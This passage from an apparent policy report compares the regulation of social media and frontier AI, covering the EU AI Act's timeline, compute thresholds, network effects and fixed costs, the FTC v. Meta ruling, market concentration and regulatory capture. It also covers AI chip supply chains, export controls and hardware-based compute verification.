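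Companies have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, fewer than 4 percent of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9 percent did so two years later. The bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, and that broader share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Before AI is useful, a company may need to reorganise work, protect confidential data and decide who checks the results. AI companies are an exception. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September.

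For consumer chatbots, the speed of adoption matters most. A company with 800 million users can harm many people through a small flaw, even if its model never improves. Slow uptake by firms gives workers and regulators some time to respond to economic disruption. It protects much less against dangerous capabilities, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

### How the EU AI Act aged

The EU's AI Act shows what happens when the technology changes while legislators are still working:

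| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | December 2020 | April 2021 |
| Political agreement | April 2022 | December 2023 |
| Entry into force | November 2022 | August 2024 |
| First major duties | August 2023, largest platforms | February 2025, banned uses |
| Duties for general-purpose models | None | August 2025 |
| Last major duties | February 2024 | August 2028 |

The original proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose. It treated software for choosing job applicants as high-risk, for example, but not spam filters. A language model fits this scheme badly because the same model can screen applicants, write poems and find flaws in software. Member states had already begun to discuss general-purpose systems when ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, but ChatGPT's success made these systems one of the main disputes in the negotiations. The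 final law has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable.

The EU could make this change because it had not finished the law. If ChatGPT had appeared in 2025, legislators would have needed an amendment or a new act. An early proposal can therefore be useful even if its content is outdated, because legislators can revise it.

The high-risk rules also fell behind because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. In July 2026, an amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of the new dates is more than six and a half years after the proposal. The EU could act quickly on a narrow harm that almost everyone condemned. The same amendment banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from December 2026.

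### Rules that might age more slowly

One remedy is to let a regulator adjust a law's thresholds. The European Commission can change the AI Act's training-compute threshold without a new law. Under California's SB 53, a state agency recommends updated definitions every year, but the legislature still has to adopt them. Adjusting a threshold works only if the regulator can reliably measure which models meet it. A law passed in 2025 for models with horizons above 20 hours would have seemed well ahead of the technology, but within a year METR could not have determined whether it covered Mythos Preview. Frequent changes also make it harder for companies to plan and give them more opportunities to lobby.

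Process regulation depends less on the state of the technology. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks of their services every year and reduce them. The law was drafted before ChatGPT, but the Commission used it in March 2024 to question eight large services about generative AI risks. But a company can complete every assessment and still release something dangerous. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good assessment, and the AI Act's late standards show how long that can take.

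The policy analyst Dean Ball would go further and regulate the company instead of the model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover ordinary models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Even an adjustable threshold treats "the model" as a stable object, but developers update their models almost weekly and may eventually let them learn continuously. Many thresholds designed before reasoning models would have missed them. A rule for frontier developers could cover their security and research practices as well as all their models, including those they use only internally.

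This fits the events of 2026 better than a rule that begins at release. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, and any acceleration of AI research would also begin inside the companies. OpenAI thinks the law should require developers to report signs that AI is speeding up AI development. But Lorica asks what would count as AI-driven self-improvement, and the dispute over Anthropic's figures suggests that companies could answer very differently.

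Regulating companies rather than models still requires a threshold, because the law must say which companies it covers. By Ball's own estimate, a capability that is expensive today may cost a tenth as much within about a year, so a firm too small for the law to cover could soon build what only the largest firms can build now. SB 53 combines both approaches by placing its strictest duties on developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold and earned more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. This spares small businesses, but a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and no sales yet would escape those duties. Legislators could add a trigger based on what the model can do, but the law would then depend again on tests that go out of date.

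## Why platforms and frontier AI developers are few: network effects and compute costs

Few companies dominate social media and few can build frontier AI, so Sanders and Schneier counted monopolization among the attributes that the two technologies share. But the causes differ. A big platform is hard to replace mainly because people want to be where other users already are, while a frontier model is hard to match mainly because it costs so much to build. A remedy for network effects may therefore do little about compute costs, and vice versa.

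### How network effects protect a platform

To measure how much protection a network effect gives, suppose a platform is worth *V* + *bN* to each user, where *V* is the quality of the service itself, *N* is the number of users and *b* is the value that each additional user adds. A new platform has quality *v* and *n* users. Someone who decides alone will switch only if

*v* − *V* > *b*(*N* − *n*)

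The entrant's quality must therefore exceed the incumbent's by more than *b* times the gap in users. If an extra million users makes a platform worth $1 a year more to each user, and the incumbent has 100 million more users, the entrant must be more than $100 a year better. Yet if everyone moved at once, any improvement in quality would be enough. The students who would have paid to have their whole university taken off TikTok faced a similar coordination problem.

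Leaving also takes time, and users may lose photographs or followers. If this switching cost is *s*, the entrant's advantage must exceed *b*(*N* − *n*) + *s*. In the example, a switching cost of $20 would raise the required advantage to $120.

Multi-homing, or using several competing services at once, weakens both barriers. People who keep their old account don't lose their friends or photographs, so a new app only has to be worth the trouble of using one more. Platforms then compete for users' time instead of their accounts.

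The formula also exaggerates the barrier by treating all users as equally valuable. Most people care far more about a few dozen friends than about a hundred million strangers, so a new platform can start with one group whose members know one another, as Facebook did at Harvard.

### How the court judged Meta's market

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which the agency had originally allowed. The FTC argued that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe formed a separate market for keeping up with friends, and that Meta had protected a monopoly in this market by buying its rivals.

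In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He concluded that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube. Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They spent most of that time watching videos, largely from strangers.

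Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List paid some of his 6,000 participants $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they reduced it by about two-thirds. He then compared how they spent the freed time with how they had spent their time before. People who cut back on Instagram turned to TikTok 2.7 times as much as expected from their earlier habits, to YouTube 2.5 times and to Snapchat 2.1 times. India's 2020 ban on TikTok provided similar evidence. Nine months later, Indians spent over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while use in a comparison group of countries had not changed.

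If the market includes TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent on these apps. If it excludes YouTube, Meta had 54 percent, down from 58 percent in 2022. According to the opinion, the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75 percent of its market.

Network effects mattered less than the FTC's case required. The U.S. District Court accepted that TikTok would need many people using it socially to reproduce a traditional social network. But a feed of strangers' videos mainly needs a large library and a good recommendation algorithm, and TikTok had both. In the formula, *b* had shrunk. Most Americans also multi-homed, meaning they used several of these apps, which is why Judge Boasberg measured time instead of accounts.

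The evidence was not conclusive. Competition lawyers usually ask whether users would leave if a monopolist made its product about 5 percent worse or more expensive, and Boasberg acknowledged that nothing in the record measured this directly. A payment of $4 an hour is a much stronger incentive to leave than a change of that size. A monopolist may also have already made its product so poor that people will accept weak substitutes. The FTC raised this problem, known as the Cellophane fallacy, without success.

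The ruling is also narrow. Boasberg decided only that Meta has no monopoly now, and he said a separate market may have existed when the FTC approved the purchases or when it sued. On appeal, the FTC argued that the date of the lawsuit should count (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). In October, it was still asking the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

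Both sides of the argument about acting early can use this case. The ruling came thirteen years after Meta bought Instagram, far too late to protect a young competitor. Yet TikTok reduced Meta's share without help from a court. Nobody knows how an independent Instagram would have affected that share.

### Why frontier AI has high fixed costs

A person who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing directly when a stranger joins, so *b* is close to zero. The main barrier is the fixed cost of developing the model, which is the same however many people use it. If *F* is the fixed cost, *Q* the number of users and *c* the cost of serving one more user, the average cost per user is

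*F*/*Q* + *c*

A fixed cost of $1 billion comes to $1 per user for a developer with a billion users and $100 per user for a developer with ten million. If serving each user costs another $5, their average costs are $6 and $105 per user. At a price of $10, the large developer would make a profit and the small one would lose $95 per user.

Money can overcome the barrier of compute costs more easily than it can overcome a network effect. An investor can pay for a training run but can't buy a new platform the friendships that people have on Facebook. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for large AI models, reported that the company had the third-ranked model within 17 months.

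The same model can be used to estimate how many developers can survive. If customers together pay $10 billion more than it costs to serve them, and each developer has a fixed cost of $1 billion, the market can support ten developers. If the fixed cost rises to $5 billion, it can support only two, but if revenue also rises fivefold, it can support ten again. Korinek and Vipra found it unclear whether fixed costs or revenue would rise faster. Competition also lowers prices, so the real number could be smaller than these estimates unless investors accept losses for years.

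Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, a figure Korinek and Vipra cite. This excludes salaries and experiments before the final training run. Spending on computing for the largest models had been growing about 3.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, such a run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026, though this projection is not based on any company's accounts.

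Capital spending is easier to observe. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reported that the four companies planned to spend 77 percent more than the year before. Much of this money goes to cloud services and running models, and a developer can rent computers instead of building a data centre, so the total isn't the cost of entering the market. But the scale of the facilities shows why few developers can train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

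Fixed costs in AI also recur. Korinek and Vipra counted six updates to OpenAI's leading model within 18 months of GPT-4's release. A company that stops spending soon falls behind, so an early lead gives less lasting protection than a large network does. But an entrant that raises enough money for one model may be unable to pay for the next.

Economies of scale matter less when each use is expensive. Korinek and Vipra described the cost of running a model as low, which was reasonable for short chatbot answers in 2024, but an agent that works for hours needs much more computing. If serving each customer costs $5,000 a year, the small developer's extra $99 of fixed cost per customer hardly affects the price. The largest companies may still have an advantage if they can buy chips and electricity for less.

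### How many frontier developers are there?

The count depends on the definition:

| What is counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a model better than the original GPT-4 in a public ranking | 14 | September 2024 |
| Companies within 50 points of the leader in the same ranking | 5 | September 2024 |
| Public models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | April 2025 |
| Public models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | 2 | April 2025 |
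| Companies in first place on Artificial Analysis's index during the month | 2 | September 2026 |

Korinek and Vipra took the 2024 counts from LMSYS, a ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers. A 50-point lead meant people preferred the higher-ranked model's answer about 57 percent of the time, so the five leading companies offered close substitutes. A company whose model merely beat the original GPT-4, by then 18 months old, could be much further behind.

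Revenue can give a different picture from performance. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, partly through Microsoft's products. In August 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* reported very large sales at two companies. Google and Meta would also pass a test based on total company revenue, because they earn so much from advertising.

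The compute counts come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many models will cross legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. When *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) examined this threshold in July 2024, only one model available in the EU was officially reported to have crossed it, although estimates put several others above it.

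Kumar and Manning projected that the total computing used for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that some of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP (median 81). Both ranges are 90 percent intervals.

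The paper also considers a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The median forecast for this threshold stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. The forecasts support Ball's objection to fixed thresholds, while a moving threshold would still cover only a small group of models trained with the most compute. As the largest runs grow, however, it would stop covering new models of a given size, even if they were just as dangerous as before.

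These are forecasts of the number of models, and one company may release several. The EU's law would exclude some of these models, such as those offered only in China, but might cover companies that modify someone else's model. Kumar and Manning relied on a database of notable models, which probably misses many smaller ones.

Counting these companies does not establish how much power they have. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, reviews economists' warnings that high concentration may reflect efficient companies winning customers, and that measured concentration depends on how the market is defined. In the Meta case, the company's share was 30 percent with YouTube included in the market and 54 percent without it.

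### Will one company take the whole market?

Platform markets have often begun with many competitors losing money, until most gave up and one or a few survivors could earn large profits. Korinek and Vipra name four causes: economies of scale and scope, network effects, usage data that improves the product, and users' reluctance to switch. Each strengthens whichever company is already ahead. Korinek and Vipra worry that AI might follow the same path.

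So far, no frontier AI developer has kept a large lead for long. In September 2023, GPT-4 was significantly ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. The leading model has continued to change every few months.

Open-weight models also limit what a leading developer can charge, since nobody will pay much extra for an answer that a free model can give. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, ranked well above the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so open-weight models took at most 16 months to catch up with it. A gap remains at the top. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported a score of 46.3 for Xiaomi's best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index in September, when Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 58. This gap may not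 matter for drafting a letter, but it might matter a great deal for finding a flaw in well-defended software. The chatbot market could therefore remain competitive while very few companies have the most dangerous capabilities.

People who ask a chatbot occasional questions can switch fairly easily, and they can use two chatbots without persuading friends to join them. A business can send its requests to a different model if its software works with both. But monthly subscriptions are an obstacle, because most people will not pay for three at once.

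An assistant's memory of its user creates the kind of lock-in that Sanders and Schneier expected, and it raises *s* even if *b* stays at zero. Agents could raise *s* further once people have given them access to their accounts and taught them how an office works.

Companies that can distribute AI through their existing products also have an advantage, whatever the quality of their models. Google and Microsoft have added AI to their email and office software, where people encounter it without seeking it out. An independent developer with a slightly better chatbot has to persuade those people to try it.

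An ecosystem of agents and tools could create the network effect that chatbots lack. Software companies want to build tools for the agent with the most users, so each additional user could make the agent more valuable to the others by attracting more tools. OpenAI invited people to make customised versions of ChatGPT in November 2023, and within about a year they had made more than 100,000. Common standards would weaken the network effect by letting the same tool work with every agent, which would help new agents much as multi-homing helps new platforms.

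The evidence on data is less clear. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market in which users supply data, data improves the model and the better model attracts users. The simulation varies the strength of this loop to find where competition gives way to monopoly, but does not establish how strong the loop is in reality. Korinek and Vipra say user data is not the main source of improvement in these models, and cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging company can catch up if extra data soon becomes less useful.

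Another possible loop is unique to AI. A company with better internal models could build the next model faster, and so pull away even if customers switched freely. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic is some evidence for this, but it doesn't show that one company is pulling ahead of the others, and rivals can use AI in their research too.

The evidence therefore fits a market with a few strong developers better than a coming monopoly. This conclusion is more certain for models than for assistants with long memories and agents with access to a user's accounts, because those products are newer and users have had less time to become dependent on them.

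### Companies with both a platform and a frontier model

Some companies are in both industries. Google owns YouTube and develops Gemini, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own models, and Elon Musk's companies run X and develop Grok. Their strength in social media can give them an advantage in AI.

Owning a platform gives an AI developer an advantage in data. Korinek and Vipra report that Google and Meta have trained models on material from their public platforms and that xAI has used posts from X, while companies with large collections of data were restricting other developers' access. A platform company can also use advertising revenue to pay for years of losses on a model, and it can offer the model to its existing users.

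Developers without a platform also depend on the large technology companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that these companies are among Anthropic's biggest investors, suppliers and customers. Microsoft initially became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through its investment in the company. This gave Microsoft considerable influence over a company whose models competed with those Microsoft was developing.

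Facebook's purchase of Instagram is relevant to recent deals between large technology companies and AI start-ups. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. A competition authority that examines only formal mergers could miss such deals, although they may remove a competitor as effectively as a merger would. To assess such a deal, an authority would also have to decide whether the start-up could have survived alone, since rising fixed costs may have led it to sell.

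### Which remedies address which barrier

Interoperability means that users of different services can communicate, or that software can work with either service. For a social network, it directly removes the gap in users. If someone on a small platform can exchange posts with everyone on Facebook, both platforms offer *b* times the combined number of users, and the entrant only needs a better product. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest messaging services to interoperate with rivals.

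Data portability, the right to take one's data to a competitor, makes switching easier but does not reduce an incumbent's lead in users. It therefore works better for AI assistants than for social media platforms, provided the new assistant can use the old one's records.

| Remedy | Friends on a platform | Memory in an assistant | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | Removes the gap in users | Helps if standards cover memory | No direct effect |
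| Data portability | Friends stay behind | Lowers the cost of leaving | No direct effect |
| Release of open weights | No effect | No effect | Spares others the cost |
| Publicly funded computing | No effect | No effect | Lowers the cost to entrants |

Easier switching can reduce an entrant's average costs by bringing it more users. If its users rise from 10 million to 50 million, the fixed cost per user in the earlier example falls from $100 to $20. But the entrant must still raise the $1 billion before it has a product to offer. The government-built AI that Sanders and Schneier proposed would address this problem directly, because taxpayers would cover the fixed cost of each new generation of models.

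Limits on combining data could stop a company from carrying an advantage from its platform into AI. The Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms to get users' consent before combining personal data across services. According to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because Facebook and Instagram users had to either accept this combination or pay for a subscription. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring AI and cloud companies to keep some data separate and not use it for new models.

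They also recommend sharing research and releasing open weights, but warn that these measures may conflict with safety. More competition among consumer chatbots could give people better privacy or fewer advertisements, but more developers with dangerous capabilities would mean more places where something could go wrong. If each developer had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be 4.9 percent with five developers and 18.2 percent with 20. The 1 percent figure is invented, and each developer's risk might rise as competitors rush to release models. If there were only one developer, however, its owners could gain extraordinary economic and political power.

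### Why small numbers help regulators and lobbyists

A regulator with 50 inspectors can assign ten to each of five companies. If its threshold later covers 100 of them, it has one inspector for every two companies. A small group of companies is also easier to bring to a meeting or monitor for sudden changes.

The small number of companies also makes regulatory capture more likely, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Suppose a rule costs an industry $1 billion and benefits the public by $3 billion. Five equal companies would each lose $200 million and have good reason to spend heavily to fight it. A thousand companies would each lose $1 million and might leave the lobbying to others. Each of 300 million citizens would gain $10, too little for most to do anything. A regulator also needs people who understand frontier models, and with so few developers it will often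 have to hire from the companies it supervises.

Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials could act quickly because they had only two companies to deal with. They lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, so outsiders had little chance to judge whether the reasons were good.

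Anthropic later shared a draft bill privately with legislators. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the bill would have overridden state rules on disclosure and incident reporting and let companies pay the evaluators of their models. After the draft leaked and drew strong criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. The episode is evidence that Anthropic tried to influence its own regulation, but not that it had captured the government. Large developers also disagree with one another. When the head of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory body for AI, the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

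Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that covers AI as well as privacy and competition in the wider technology industry. Such an agency would depend less on a handful of AI developers for staff and information. But it would oversee companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft in several markets at once, so it would still face the most powerful lobbyists.

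## AI chips as a point of regulatory control

Few companies develop frontier AI, and even fewer supply them with chips. This makes chip supply a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that controlling them controls everything downstream. A new social media platform can start on ordinary computers that many companies sell, but frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. These are physical objects that governments can count, license or withhold.

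### From lithography machine to trained model

The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips generally require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Chip factories use these machines to make chips that other companies design. In 2020, Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips and South Korea's Samsung had the rest, according to figures cited in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

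AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The American company Nvidia dominates AI chip design and had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) in the early 2020s. That share excludes the chips Google designs for itself, which are a different type.

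Data centres house the finished chips. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the chip rental market, and most large developers belong to or partner with one of these companies. To train a frontier model, a developer connects tens of thousands of chips and runs them together for weeks or months.

These market shares are several years old, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated, with a few factories producing virtually all high-end AI chips.

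### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies supply it. Social media has some of these properties in a weaker form.

Compute is detectable because large clusters need a lot of power and space. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Its owner needs permits and a large electricity connection, and the building is usually visible in satellite images, although these don't show what the chips are doing. Facebook, by contrast, began in a student dormitory, where no inspector would have noticed it. A social media platform is easy to find once it has users, but the effects of Facebook's ranking software on people were always harder to detect.

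Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone who has read the paper describing an algorithm can use the idea. Competitors can also copy social media features, as Instagram did with TikTok's format.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed. The closest equivalent for social media is the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform reaches that threshold only after it has spread, whereas a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anybody uses the model. Both user counts and training compute are only rough proxies for harm.

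The small number of AI chip suppliers has the closest parallel in social media, because Apple and Google control the main app stores and a few cloud companies host much of the internet. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host, and Apple readmitted it that spring after it agreed to stricter moderation. Congress later used the same points of control in its law against TikTok, which prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or hosting the app.

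Governments could have enforced many social media rules through app stores. But app stores can block only a finished product, which people can often still reach through a browser, and Parler was able to find another host after Amazon dropped it. Chip controls can stop a developer from training a model, and a developer that loses access to chips made by TSMC has no comparable manufacturer to turn to.

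### How long a training run takes

Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. If a training run needs *C* operations and uses *N* chips, each with a top speed of *s* operations per second, and the chips achieve a share *u* of that speed, then

time = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u*)

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, at 40 percent utilisation. Together they do 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days:

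| Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Power for the chips and their servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 13 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 128 megawatts |

The power figures apply Sastry and colleagues' estimate for H100 servers and leave out cooling, storage and networking between servers.

A regulator who knows where the large clusters are can use this arithmetic to work out who is able to train a model of a given size and how soon. A company with 1,000 chips can't realistically reach 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size uses about 69 million chip-hours however many chips share the work, and a cloud company that rents out the chips has to bill for those hours, which leaves a record. If a developer reports a much smaller run, an inspector can ask what the other hours were for.

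But the regulator cannot tell from these figures what the model learned or whether it is dangerous. The regulator also gets less warning as clusters grow, from most of a year with 10,000 chips to a month with 100,000.

### Thresholds in European and American law

Developers whose models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered data centres that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which would take 100,000 of the chips in the example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also use a threshold of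 10^26 operations.

All these rules depend on developers reporting their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the figures.

### Export controls on chips and on rented computing

The strongest measures already in force are export controls, which the United States adopted mainly to slow China's military and technological progress. In October 2022, it banned sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and restricted sales of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later.

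These rules left a gap because a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had advised that selling computing as a service was not an export. In November 2026, it issued a rule against such rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

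The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 H100 chips. At the speed in the example, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP and about 13 months to perform 10^25. The limit is low enough to prevent a frontier training run at one site. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it simply by dividing a run between them, but inspectors would have to discover that the centres were linked.

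The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there can avoid the requirement by filing monthly reports. Courts may decide that BIS has exceeded its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it did not already have that authority.

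The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. A Chinese company may thus rent American chips to rank videos without its host needing a licence, but the host might need one if the company wants to use the chips to train a large language model.

Congress may go further. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both houses had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would stop, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies in allied countries, including ASML. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. Congress had not yet passed the bills.

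### Which checks are ready to use

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related measures by how close they were to working in April 2026. Some measures appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls, reporting of training runs, refusing cloud access |
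| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only if several governments approve |

The measures that are ready mostly let a government supervise companies that at least partly cooperate. For example, software can recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the training. A treaty between rivals would need the less mature measures, because neither side could rely on the other's records.

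Methods for checking a chip's location have advanced since Ansari's survey. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

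In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association called the tracking required by the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told one of the bill's supporters in Congress that it could do the tracking. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs but that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for refusing to install it.

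This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that tracking would stop a determined smuggler, who could leave the software off. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, a point that *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) makes about companies that rent chips abroad.

Controls inside the chip would be harder to avoid. A meter could count operations and stop the chip at a limit, or the chip could slow to 1 percent of its speed unless the authorities regularly renewed its licence. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, so governments could not rely on them before late 2031. Attackers who hold a chip can also tamper with it. Ansari thinks the realistic goal is to make tampering expensive and detectable, much as nuclear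 inspectors do with seals and cameras. A political objection may be harder to overcome, since few countries would want to depend on chips that the United States could switch off.

### Smuggling, licensed sales and Chinese chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than seven weeks. The charges are unproven, and smugglers might not be able to assemble all their chips in one place. Ansari also quotes an assessment that diversion has been relatively small.

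The United States has also chosen to allow sales of some advanced chips to China. In January 2026, it began to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200, two generations behind the company's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that exports to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers and that a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

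*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why. By then, the largest shipment, about 600,000 H200s, was waiting in Hong Kong because China, the country the controls were meant to restrict, had withheld permission to import them on a large scale. Its government wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

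Several Chinese internet companies had still obtained about 10,000 H200s each. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 in the example, so any one of these companies could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days if it put all its chips in one cluster.

In the longer term, China's own chip production limits what export controls can achieve. Experts disagree about how far behind Chinese chipmakers are. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in important equipment and another that some of its chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. China was pursuing independence in chipmaking long before the 2022 controls, but the controls may be speeding up that effort by guaranteeing customers for its chipmakers.

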